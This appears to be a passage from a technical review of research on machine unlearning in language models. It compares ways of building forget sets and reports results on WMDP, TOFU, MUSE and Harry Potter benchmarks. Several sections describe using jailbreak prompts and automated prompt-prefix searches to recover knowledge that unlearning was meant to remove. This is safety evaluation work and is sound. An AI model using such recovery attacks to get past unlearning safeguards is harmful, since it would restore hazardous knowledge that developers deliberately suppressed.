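For the Harry Potter novels, Zhu and colleagues compared the natural forget set, excerpts from the books, with a textbook set about the Harry Potter world. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the stories. Average utility was 28.1 with the textbook set and 15.9 with the excerpts.

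Errors in the printed results make this gap uncertain. For RR on Mistral and ELM on Llama 3, the two sets have identical test scores but different utilities, so someone evidently copied a row. For RMU on Mistral, the printed general-ability loss for the excerpts is 37.9%, but the scores beside it imply about 3%. If those scores are right, the excerpts' result would be about 30, close to the textbook set's 31.6. In the three remaining pairs, which have no serious inconsistencies, the textbook set wins by 4, 15 and 23 points.

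So the advantage is probably real, but smaller than the averages suggest. A page of a novel is mostly dialogue and description, and unlearning on it may damage the model's ordinary English more than its knowledge of the plot. A textbook passage names a character and states what the character did, which is closer to the content of the exam questions. Keyword-matched sets may have the same problem as the novel. A forum post that mentions "varroa" in passing belongs to the domain, but it may contribute very little to the unlearning.

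### Diversity, relevance and the choice of writer

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the three-stage pipeline works better than asking for textbook chapters because its text is more varied. To test this, they removed the stages one at a time and measured repetition with Self-BLEU, which is higher when the texts in a set share more word sequences.

| Version of the pipeline | Biosecurity: Self-BLEU | Biosecurity: utility | Cybersecurity: Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity: utility |
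|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| No bullet points or audiences | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Chapters on the domain only | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Every stage of the pipeline made the text more varied. In cybersecurity, this had almost no effect on unlearning. In biosecurity, the full pipeline did best, but the most repetitive version beat the two intermediate versions, which doesn't fit the explanation that more diverse text improves unlearning.

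The individual runs weaken the case further. In biosecurity, three quarters of the full pipeline's gain over the simplest version comes from RR on Llama 3. Utility for that pair was 21.4 with the full pipeline and 5.0 with the simplest version. With RMU, the simplest version was better on both models. For Harry Potter, the full pipeline averaged 28.1 and the simplest version 21.7, but the copied rows affect the first figure. Variety seems to matter for some methods and hardly at all for others. Removing a stage also changes what the text is about, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

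Two large language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2-VL-72B, also compared random pairs of samples and chose the one more relevant to the domain. In biosecurity, both rated the textbook samples more relevant than those from every other set, including the WMDP papers. But the WMDP papers were the better forget set in five of six pairs. A technical paper on one virus looks less relevant to the word "biosecurity" than a passage explaining what biosecurity is, but it may contain far more of what the exam tests. A builder who asks a language model to rate relevance should therefore describe the knowledge to remove, not just name the field.

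Finally, they asked whether the pipeline needs GPT-4o-mini. They had Mistral and Llama 3 write textbook sets of their own and used RR to unlearn each model with all three. For Harry Potter the writer made no difference worth mentioning. For biosecurity it made a large one:

| Writer of the biosecurity set | Utility on Mistral | Utility on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| Mistral | 29.0 | 18.1 |
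| Llama 3 | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The forget set that Mistral generated almost matched the WMDP papers, which scored 29.4 on Mistral with RR. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to avoid a commercial model. However, Llama 3 generated the worst set for both models, including itself. Some models evidently write better biosecurity textbooks than others, and a model does not always write the best forget set for itself.

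### BiForget: drawing the set from the target model

*From Domains to Instances* takes the opposite view. Its method, BiForget, has the target model write the forget set, on the theory that the text will then match what that model has learned. The model first lists important points in the domain, such as characters or concepts. Fixed templates, which GPT-5 wrote once, turn each point into questions and requests for information, and BiForget adds the model's answers to the set if they belong to the domain. It stops when new batches change the average distance in meaning between answers by less than 0.001.

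A second stage targets knowledge that ordinary questions don't elicit. It adds 1,000 texts that the model generates in response to jailbreak prompts. It also tests 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and keeps those to which the model assigns such a high probability that it may have memorised them.

The paper supports the theory with a short mathematical argument. Let p<sub>f</sub> be the distribution of the text the model should forget, and q the distribution of the synthetic text. Let g<sub>f</sub> and g(q) be the average weight updates that each would produce. If similar texts produce similar updates, then

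$$\lVert g(q)-g_f\rVert \;\le\; L\,W_1(q,p_f)$$

where W<sub>1</sub> is a distance between the two distributions and L limits how fast the update changes as the text changes. The closer the synthetic text is to the real text, the closer its update must be to the right one. So far this is sound. The paper then assumes that the target model's own text is closer to p<sub>f</sub> than another model's would be, and concludes that its update is closer too.

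Neither step is secure. The first is the claim in question, and Llama 3's poor biosecurity set counts against it. The second doesn't follow even if the first is true, because the formula only sets an upper limit on each error, and a set with a higher limit can still have the smaller error.

The experiments are more persuasive. They compare BiForget with the WMDP, textbook, Filter and Keyword sets on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE, an earlier method from some of the same researchers. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over the three methods:

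| Forget set | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| BiForget | 26.8 | 29.7 | 60.3 |
| WMDP | 30.9 | 26.4 | 60.8 |
| Textbook | 50.8 | 33.5 | 54.2 |
| Filter | 62.1 | 41.6 | 56.8 |
| Keyword | 66.1 | 38.4 | 60.8 |

BiForget did better than the expert-curated set with all three methods in biology, but the WMDP set did better with all three in cybersecurity. The paper attributes the cybersecurity result to Llama 3's weak knowledge of the subject, which limits what it can write. That is plausible, and the problem would be smaller with a stronger model. The set built using a keyword search came first in one study and close to first in the other.

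The textbook set did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Using ELM on Llama 3, they found that biology accuracy was 56.7% after unlearning with the WMDP papers and 45.0% with the textbook set. *From Domains to Instances* reports 32.2% and 60.2% for the same model, method and forget sets, with search settings taken from Zhu and colleagues. The order is reversed, and the differences between the two studies' results are larger than most of the gaps between forget sets within either study. Small differences in how researchers run and select their experiments can evidently matter more than the choice of set. A single comparison should carry little weight unless the gap is very large, like the one between the WMDP and Keyword biology sets.

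The two studies also have conflicting results for Harry Potter. *From Domains to Instances* used a model that had received extra training on the novels and scored how much ability it kept outside them. A model retrained without the books scores 74.5. After unlearning by gradient ascent, with a term that holds the model close to its original behaviour, the score was 20.7 for BiForget, 12.0 for the novels and 9.2 for the textbook set. The novels preserved more ability than the textbook set and also removed more knowledge. The extra training probably explains part of the difference, since the novels were the exact text the model had learned from. None of these unlearned models would be usable, because even the best had lost 72% of the reference score.

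BiForget also measures the relevance and diversity of the sets directly, but these scores predicted little about how much knowledge unlearning removed. Relevance is the distance between a set's texts and the domain's name in an embedding space, and diversity is the average distance between texts. The WMDP biology set came last on both, yet unlearning with it removed far more knowledge than unlearning with the textbook, Filter or Keyword sets. BiForget's own set came first on both in biology, but its diversity partly reflects odd material. One text from the jailbreak stage, printed in the paper, is a comic villain's speech about taking over the world and contains no usable biology.

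For single facts, BiForget simply has the target model rephrase each statement. On the TOFU biographies of invented authors, adding rephrasings to the original text improved forgetting with all five methods tested. When the target was 1% of the authors, the forgetting score, on a scale of 0 to 1, rose from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE but only from 0.77 to 0.79 with RMU. With 10% of the authors, no gain exceeded 0.07. Rephrasing needs no experts and would work just as well on documents from a keyword search, although nobody in these studies tried that.

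### Forget sets about people

Two other studies swap the forget set when unlearning facts about individual people. This is less like removing a dangerous domain, but TOFU, unlike WMDP, supplies the exact text from which the model learned its facts. That makes it possible to check whether the original text is the ideal forget set, by testing whether any other set works better.

*Confess What You Know* compared forget sets made of the original questions and answers with sets that a model had written from an author's name alone. One of the model-written sets came from CONFS, the paper's own method, which questions the target model and discards facts that it doesn't reproduce consistently. The paper measured removal with ROUGE-L, the share of the correct answer that appears in the model's reply. Before unlearning, the score was about 0.98 for both the target authors and others. Gradient ascent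 on the original text lowered it by nearly the same amount for both groups, to 0.54 for the targets and 0.57 for the others. With the CONFS set, the scores were 0.37 for the targets and 0.85 for the others, although the set captured only 38% of the original facts by a strict count.

By the study's other measure, the probability of the correct answer, the original text removed slightly more than the CONFS set. But the CONFS set did far less damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors. TOFU's original questions follow similar patterns for every author, so training against them may suppress the pattern as well as the facts. Short, specific questions would avoid this.

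How well a forget set performs can depend on how strongly the unlearning is applied. *From Anchors to Supervision* used larger learning rates and found a different balance between forgetting and general usefulness. Gradient ascent on TOFU's original text cut ROUGE from 0.95 to 0.07, while sets written by the target model left it at about 0.45. But the original text also cut the study's measure of general usefulness from 0.63 to 0.33, compared with 0.52 for MAGE, the method the study introduces.

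The same problem affects its main experiment, on eight real public figures. It compared two sets that external models had written from Wikipedia with two that the target model had written from a name, and kept the number of training steps roughly equal. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the results were:

| Forget set | Source | Score on the target person | Score on related people and facts |
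|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MAGE | Target model, step by step | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| ELUDe | Wikipedia and GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| RWKU | Wikipedia and GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| DirectQA | Target model, asked directly | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The MAGE set, built without any external text, produced the most forgetting and the most damage to related knowledge. The four sets rank in the same order in both columns, so MAGE may only produce stronger unlearning rather than select better material. A fair test would compare the sets at equal damage.

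Language models make things up, so the forget sets they write will contain false statements. *From Anchors to Supervision* had GPT-4 mark each item in MAGE's sets as correct or incorrect, and then built sets with anywhere from 0% to 100% correct items. With gradient ascent, the share of correct items hardly affected the results. Forgetting did weaken when the sets covered less of the target knowledge. Errors therefore appear to matter less than gaps in coverage, at least in forget sets about people. A false statement about a person still contains the name and the kind of facts that go with it, which may be enough to direct the unlearning. It remains an open question whether the same is true of technical procedures, where details matter more.

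### Whether the knowledge stays gone

Zhu and colleagues do not test whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. They neither attack the unlearned models with adversarial prompts nor fine-tune them to see whether the knowledge returns. They also test only with multiple-choice questions, and only on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

*From Domains to Instances* also runs an automated search for prompts that bring the answers back. Under this attack, models unlearned with BiForget's sets gave fewer correct answers than models unlearned with the other sets. On one biology question printed in the paper, the attack recovered the correct answer from the RMU models unlearned with the WMDP, textbook, Keyword and Filter sets, but not from the one unlearned with BiForget's set. The choice of forget set can affect how well unlearning holds up against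 such prompts, even when ordinary scores are close.

The evidence for the jailbreak and memorisation stage is weaker. The paper tested the stage's contribution only with plain gradient ascent on Harry Potter, in a model whose general ability had already fallen to zero. Without the stage, a statistical test detected more traces of the novels, but this is weak evidence about how the stage would affect a working model. The paper also does not fine-tune the unlearned models, so it leaves open how well the removal would hold up once someone else has the weights.

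## Experiments that shrink the forget set to a sample or to its keywords

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, RMU used no more than 400 texts from any forget set, even when the set held 20,000. If a few hundred texts are enough, a few dozen might be too, and most of the words in them might be unnecessary. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas on WMDP in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*. They first reduced the forget set to a random sample of its documents, then kept only the technical words in that sample.

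Pal and colleagues came close to testing keyword lists, but they took their keywords from documents that came from experts' work, whereas a keyword list is used to find the documents in the first place.

### Thirty papers instead of 600

A coreset is a small part of a forget set that works about as well as the whole set. Pal and colleagues looked for one in WMDP's biology set, using Zephyr-7B, one of the models in Li and colleagues' original tests. Pal and colleagues' "full" set is the first 600 of the 24,453 released papers, the same number RMU uses in its standard WMDP setup. A 5% sample is 30 papers, or about one in 800 of those released.

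They scored forgetting as 100 minus WMDP accuracy, so guessing gives 75. These are the results for RMU, with the figures for samples averaged over five random draws:

| Forget set | Passes through the set | Forgetting score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 35.4 | 58.5 |
| 600 papers | 1 | 69.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 papers | 10 | 72.4 | 56.7 |
| 30 papers | 20 | 72.0 | 56.7 |

The samples perform about as well as the full set. Their forgetting scores are a little higher, but the difference is not much larger than the variation between draws (a standard deviation of 1.8 points for 30 papers). Their MMLU scores are almost a point lower.

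The effect depends on making extra passes over the coreset. In every row but the first, the model processes 600 papers' worth of text. RMU worked even with six papers, but only after more than 70 passes. A coreset therefore reduces the work of collecting documents but doesn't reduce computation.

The other combinations gave similar results. With NPO, the 30 papers scored 72.5 and the full set 74.1, although NPO needed about 5% of the papers, compared with 1% for RMU. In cybersecurity, RMU scored 73.3 with the sample and 73.6 with the full set. NPO scored 67.2 and 68.2, but its standard deviation was 4.2 points, so a single sample could give a worse result.

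Pal and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark for removing the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. With RMU, a model's score for reciting the novels fell from 99.6 to 5.4 with the full set and to 4.0 with a 5% sample. The sample also preserved more of the knowledge the model should keep, with a score of 54.6 compared with 40.3 for the full set. For the news articles, RMU's score for knowledge of the target text averaged 13.0 with 5% samples, but the standard deviation was 17.2, so some samples must have worked far better than others.

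### Whether a chosen sample beats a random one

Pal and colleagues tried three alternatives to picking papers at random: by how strongly each paper changes the model during unlearning, how typical its activations are, and how well the model seems to have memorised it. With 30 papers and RMU, these scored 72.6, 73.8 and 69.5 in biology, compared with 72.0 for random choice. The largest gain is no larger than the variation between random samples.

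Selection seems to matter more for what the model keeps than for what it forgets. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, unlearned short facts grouped by topic from Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the 10% of facts in each topic with the most unusual activations, because forget sets with more varied activations did more damage. After gradient ascent, the model gave almost no correct answers about the target facts, whichever forget set was used. But its score for general usefulness fell from 0.43 to 0.35 with their selection, to 0.21 with a random subset of the same size and to 0.18 with all the facts.

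*GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) builds a forget set from a few examples of what the model should forget. It computes the average weight update that the examples would produce, searches a mixed corpus for texts that produce similar updates, and keeps a small group whose combined update approximates the target. It then subtracts that direction from the updates of the remaining texts and picks a varied retain set from what is left. One test started with 20 biosecurity examples and searched a collection of 200 such items mixed with 20,000 ordinary medical ones. *GRACE* usually preserved more general ability than earlier selection methods at a similar level of forgetting.

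This method could replace a keyword list when someone has a few good examples but doesn't know the vocabulary. However, it requires an update for every text in the corpus, which takes far more compute than matching words, so a large crawl would probably still need a keyword search first.

The choice of examples can also affect forgetting when a model can infer the target fact from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares forget sets of 236 examples, with and without the facts that support the target facts. Including supporting facts raised the forgetting score with all five methods tested, by 0.03 to 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1. It also caused more collateral damage with every method, lowering the study's local utility score by 0.03 to 0.11.

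For someone with a keyword-matched set, the main benefit of a small sample may be that a person can check all of it. Random sampling doesn't improve precision. If 76% of the matched documents are about beekeeping, about 7 of a random 30 will be about something else, but a beekeeper can read all 30 and replace those 7. Nobody in these studies tried this, and Pal and colleagues drew their samples only from ready-made benchmark sets.

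### Training on the keywords alone

To find out why so few papers are enough, Pal and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to mark the relevant words in the sampled text. They kept only those words, in their original order. A sentence such as "In late winter the beekeeper moves the honey closer to the cluster" might become "beekeeper honey cluster". They then ran RMU on the resulting strings for 300 passes.

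The keyword strings produced most, but not all, of the forgetting that the whole papers did, at every sample size. This was so even though, for a 5% sample, the model made 15 times as many passes through the strings as through the whole papers. Each string was much shorter than its paper, so the amounts of training are hard to compare.

The "keywords" also covered most of the technical vocabulary in a biomedical paper, because the prompt asked for every word related to chemistry, biology or disease. The strings preserved how often each word occurred and which words occurred near it. A keyword list written in advance has none of this information, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can unlearn from such a list.

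Pal and colleagues also had the unlearned models continue passages from the forget set, including one about bacteria in urine samples and one about vaccines. The model unlearned on the full set produced runs of backslashes, hash signs and line breaks. The one unlearned on a 5% sample mixed accented and Greek letters with fragments of English. The keyword model mostly repeated small words such as "were" and "and". Those words had been deleted from its forget set, so RMU had not scrambled the model's activations on them, which may be why they survived.

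These models write nonsense when the text resembles the forget set because RMU's loss trains them to do so. Pal and colleagues take the nonsense as a sign that the model can't recall the knowledge, but a model that had never read any biology would still write fluent English and get the facts wrong. Both passages also cover ordinary medicine that a hospital would want the model to handle.

### Rival explanations

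Pal and colleagues favour the view that a few high-impact keywords drive unlearning. They found that a random 5% of the papers contains about 14% of the full set's keywords, and suggest that this disproportionate share explains why small samples work. However, any small sample of text contains a disproportionate share of the vocabulary, because common words recur across texts.

The experiment also lacks a control that trains on an equal number of random words from the same papers. If those worked as well, selecting keywords would have no advantage. Researchers could also delete the keywords and train on the remaining text, which should cause little forgetting if the keywords contain most of the domain-specific information.

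*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, comes closest to such a control. They masked random tokens in WMDP forget text before unlearning Zephyr-7B with RMU and NPO. Masking up to about 30% of the tokens made little difference, but masking more weakened forgetting. When they had the model paraphrase each text, unlearning worked about as well as with the originals. They conclude that unlearning responds to meaning and not to shallow word patterns. But one would expect both results if unlearning depended on keywords, because a biology paper keeps most of its technical terms when it is faithfully paraphrased or when 30% of its tokens are masked.

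Pal and colleagues also raise the possibility that the benchmark is too easy. General disruption to the model can be enough to bring its score on a four-choice exam down to guessing. Open questions about narrow facts would be a harder test, especially if the researchers separately scored the topics that the 30 papers cover and those they omit. The results on the MUSE novels count somewhat against this explanation, since the sample also worked there and MUSE does not use multiple choice.

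The papers may also repeat many of the same facts, in which case 30 could cover nearly as much as 600. Pal and colleagues suspect this and expect the effect to shrink with less closely related documents. An experiment could draw all 30 papers from one subfield and test the model on the others. If its scores on them fell just as far, repetition could not be the reason.

Patil and colleagues provide some evidence that forgetting spreads to facts that the forget set does not repeat. When they applied gradient ascent to a random 90% of the facts in a topic, the score on the other 10% fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Leaving out 10% of the facts is a milder test than leaving out 95% of the documents. The score on related questions outside the topic, which the model should still have answered, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.10.

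Finally, the model may learn to fail whenever certain words appear. This fits the gibberish, the sharp drop in virology scores after RMU, and Dang, Hoang and colleagues' finding that a single forget-set token can spoil the answer to a harmless question. To test this, researchers can ask the model harmless questions that contain the technical words and target questions that avoid them. If it fails the harmless questions but answers the target questions, it is reacting to the words.

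More than one of these explanations can be true. For RMU, a breakdown that spreads across the topic seems to fit the results best. The claim about keywords remains unproven without the random-word control. If that is right, unlearning with a keyword-matched set that has poor recall could still produce good WMDP results, because the set's documents would share vocabulary with the test questions. The main concern would then be damage to the model's performance on harmless text that uses the same vocabulary.

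### How robust the small samples are

Pal and colleagues attacked the RMU models with an automated search for prompt prefixes that bring the answers back. The attack lowered the forgetting score by 21.8 points for the full set, 19.0 for the 10% samples and 20.7 for the 5% samples. Unlearning on a small sample therefore did not make the model easier to attack. The attack raised accuracy from 30.5% to 52.3% for the model unlearned on the full set, and from 28.0% to 48.7% for the model unlearned on 30 papers. In both cases, it recovered more than half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed.

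Further fine-tuning can undo unlearning. Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the NPO models on up to 600 school mathematics problems or news items, neither of which teaches the forgotten subjects. Knowledge of those subjects returned both in models unlearned on full sets and in those unlearned on samples. In some settings, most clearly when models that had unlearned biology were fine-tuned on mathematics, more of it returned, and faster, after unlearning on a sample than on the full set.

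They suggest that new training can undo unlearning when the new dataset is larger than the coreset. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small samples were repeated until they got about as many training steps as the full set. Perhaps 30 papers, repeated many times, change the model more narrowly than 600 different ones. Anyone who plans to release the weights or offer fine-tuning still has reason to prefer the full forget set.

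The models were otherwise similar. When Pal and colleagues blended the weights of a model unlearned on a sample with those of one unlearned on the full set, the forgetting score stayed roughly constant across all mixtures, which suggests that the two had reached similar solutions. The RMU models also did about equally well at every sample size on addition, subtraction and a test of truthfulness, while the NPO models varied more.

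### Applying the forget loss only to informative tokens

Deleting the text around the keywords removes the context in which the model uses them. An alternative is to keep the whole text and apply the forget loss only to the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) gave an early explanation of why this might help. If training lowers the probability of "Harry" in the line "my name is Harry", the model mainly unlearns what "my name is" means.

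Their own method gave the model a harmless alternative to predict at every position, rather than restricting the loss to selected tokens. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, which they called anchor terms, and supplied a generic replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model then predicted each next token in the text with these replacements made.

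They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, on the theory that tokens whose scores rose were specific to Harry Potter. They combined the two sets of scores as

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

where v is the list of scores for every possible next token, and ReLU keeps increases and sets decreases to zero. They took the baseline scores from the text with replacements and the reinforced ones from the original text. The highest-scoring token became the new "right answer", and they fine-tuned the original model to give it after the original text.

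On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557. Using anchor terms without the second model could produce the same familiarity score, but it lowered the HellaSwag score to 0.54. Unlike the RMU models, this model kept writing fluent English. It completed a sentence about Harry's two best friends with "a talking cat and a dragon".

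The model still leaked some knowledge. For example, it named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. Keyword lists for biology have the same problem, because biology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

Later methods do restrict or reweight the loss. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) describes Selective Unlearning, which uses two helper models, typically one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. If their probabilities for a token differ by more than a threshold, the token probably carries information specific to the forget set. The forget loss then covers that token and the two on either side. The helpers can be simple tables of how often short word sequences occur, which take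 up only about 20 megabytes.

The benefit was modest. On MUSE news, gradient ascent with a retain loss removed nearly all the target knowledge, but it also cut the score on knowledge the model should keep from 0.55 to 0.17. Selecting tokens with the simple helpers raised that score to 0.20. On TOFU's retained authors, selection raised the score from 0.39 to 0.44. Wan and colleagues did not test WMDP.

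Entropy-guided Token Weighting needs no helper models. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, start from the observation that grammar makes words like "the" easy to predict, while names and facts leave more options open. They measure the uncertainty at each position by the entropy H of the model's predictions and weight the forget loss accordingly:

$$\omega_i = \frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\log p_i(v)$$

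Here n is the number of tokens, and p<sub>i</sub>(v) is the probability of token v at position i. The weights average 1, so the method redistributes the loss without increasing it. In "the queen lays 2,000 eggs", the number would get a high weight and "eggs" a low one. A possible weakness is that facts the model knows very well may get little weight, because the model is confident about them too.

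Koh and colleagues did test WMDP, on a model with 3 billion parameters. They chose settings that brought every method to an MMLU score of about 35%, so that the other scores would be comparable. The figures are percentages correct:

| Tokens in the forget loss | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.0 | 35.8 | 45.0 |
| All, equally | 39.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| All, weighted by entropy | 36.5 | 29.8 | 35.2 |
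| Named entities only | 36.5 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

Weighting by entropy improved forgetting in biology, but so did a much cruder rule that applied the loss only to named entities tagged by standard language software. That rule selects individual words without regard to their relevance, much as a keyword list would, so its success gives some support to using a list to mark tokens. But all these models lost about half of their MMLU accuracy above chance, far more than models usually lose with RMU.

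Applying the unlearning loss only to unwanted words doesn't confine the forgetting to those words. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the unwanted words in TOFU answers and applied NPO only to those. General usefulness still fell by 74%, compared with 86% for ordinary NPO, and the model also got worse at predicting the words left out of the loss. Adding a term that trained the model to keep predicting those words made the decline much slower. A keyword-matched set could use the same remedy, with the unlisted words in each document as extra retain text.

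Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, asked how much it helps to identify the right tokens. They compared several methods on TOFU with a small Llama model, using another language model to grade the answers. The score is the percentage drop on target questions minus the percentage drop on questions the model should still answer:

| How the method picks tokens | Forget loss | Score |
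|---|---|---|
| Selective Unlearning, language model helpers | Gradient ascent | 27.2 |
| Selective Unlearning, word-sequence helpers | Gradient ascent | 39.7 |
| Entropy weighting | Gradient ascent | 39.4 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| No selection | Saturating | 41.5 |
| Correct labels | Saturating | 86.2 |
| ATWU | Saturating, modified | 78.1 |

With gradient ascent, even correct labels did no better than a simple automatic method. They helped a great deal with a saturating loss, which is p<sup>β</sup> log p for each token, where p is the token's probability. Unlike the loss used in gradient ascent, this one has a minimum, at p = e<sup>−1/β</sup>. If β is 0.2, training stops lowering a token's probability once it reaches about 0.007.

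ATWU (Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning) learns which tokens to forget during unlearning, so no one has to label them by hand. It gives a high weight to tokens that the model can stop predicting without getting worse on the retain set. Because it relies on the retain set to identify ordinary words, harmless technical words missing from that set could easily get high weights in a keyword-matched forget set.

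A well-tuned method may not need token selection. In tests by Yüce and colleagues on a larger Llama model with 8 billion parameters, RMU, which treats every token in the forget set alike, scored 85.9 and ATWU scored 91.7. They attribute RMU's much worse results in earlier comparisons to poor tuning.

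## Studies of what the selection misses and what it wrongly includes

Reweighting tokens can limit the damage a forget set does, but it can't add facts that the set lacks. Most unlearning experiments can't show which facts are missing, because they use a ready-made forget set and test. Several studies from 2026 examine the selection itself, either by comparing a forget set with its test or by adding or removing particular facts to see what changes. One of them builds its forget sets with ordinary text search, which is fairly close to keyword matching. None of them varies the length of a keyword list.

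### How much of the WMDP exam its forget sets contain

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the material tested by WMDP appears in the benchmark's own forget sets. They searched the forget set for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, excluding common function words. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions and 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

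Many of these matches are accidental. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches. In one, an answer about a special character in a password matched the word "specially" in a text about graphics memory. In another, "address" meant a location in a program's memory in the answer and a network card's identifier in the forget set. Only one of the five reflected related knowledge, and in that case the forget set contained a similar command but not the answer.

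From this they estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set. Five cases can't support such a narrow range. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from under 1% to about a third of the questions. The check can also miss real overlap, because it can't match answers made up of short words. But the examples do show that shared words exaggerate how much of the exam a forget set covers. The biology figure may be inflated too, because the biology set has about 24 times as many texts as the cybersecurity set, which makes any given word more likely to appear by chance.

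Counting how many exam answers share a word with a keyword-matched set is a poor way to estimate the set's recall. Larger sets would score higher simply because they contain more words, and a long enough list would score close to 100%.

Gaps in the forget set change what a WMDP score means. SHRED, introduced by Hu and colleagues, trains the model to stop predicting the half of the tokens in each forget text that it finds least probable, and to keep its original predictions for the rest. On Zephyr-7B, SHRED lowered WMDP cybersecurity accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, compared with almost 16 for RMU in Li and colleagues' test. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that SHRED can remove only what the forget texts contain, while RMU disrupts the model's reasoning about the whole domain.

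If that is right, a forget set can do well on WMDP with RMU even if it contains few of the facts the exam tests. With a more precise method, a good set can do badly because the exam covers other facts. The score therefore depends on how far the method's effects spread as well as on what the set contains, and rankings of forget sets under RMU are weak evidence of their recall.

Hu and colleagues treat the poor overlap as a weakness of WMDP, which seems too harsh. A forget set is only a sample of the domain, and good unlearning should also remove dangerous facts that the sample leaves out. However, WMDP can't distinguish that broader removal from general disruption.

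### Finding a song with text search

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, study the selection step directly. Each request in their benchmark, CleanSlate, is for a model to stop reciting 50 songs or books, and a program called a curator has to find the text to unlearn. The model should still recite other works and answer factual questions about those 50. The benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books. They tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

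They measure recitation by cutting each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. They give the model the first half of each window and multiply the probabilities it assigns to each successive token of the second half. The product is the chance that the model recites the second half exactly. A window counts as extractable if this chance is at least 0.001. Suppression is the percentage fall in the number of extractable windows.

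The right text is hard to find because popular lyrics appear in unexpected documents. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a restaurant review. In one training corpus, matching runs of at least five words cover 94.2% of the song and come from at least 147 documents. Matching can also select text that did not come from the song. About a fifth of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, matches a corpus that predates its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

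Jha and colleagues tested two kinds of search. The first, BM25, is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. They ran it on two corpora, one of web pages and one of mixed training data. The second, exact matching, looks for the longest runs of characters that a document shares with the work. For comparison, they also used an "evaluation-aware" curator, which returns the windows used in the test.

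They first unlearned each set with SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. Averaged over the six models, the sets from the three searches suppressed only 21–22% of the requested text, and 23–26% of the text from other works. The evaluation-aware set suppressed 99.4% of the requested text and 86.3% of the text from other works. It also lowered the average score on six general tests by 5.5 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 37.6 points.

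The searches did better on the largest model (32 billion parameters), where they suppressed 43–45% of the requested text and 31–36% of the rest.

The weak results are not an inherent limit of text search. Jha and colleagues reused the same forget sets with RMU and with UNDIAL, which lowers the score of the correct next token and trains the model to match its own predictions with that change. These are averages over three of the smaller models:

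| Forget set | Method | Requested text suppressed | Other works suppressed | General tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, web pages | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| BM25, web pages | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| BM25, web pages | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact matching | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | −0.4 |
| Exact matching | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −2.0 |
| Exact matching | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −17.6 |
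| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

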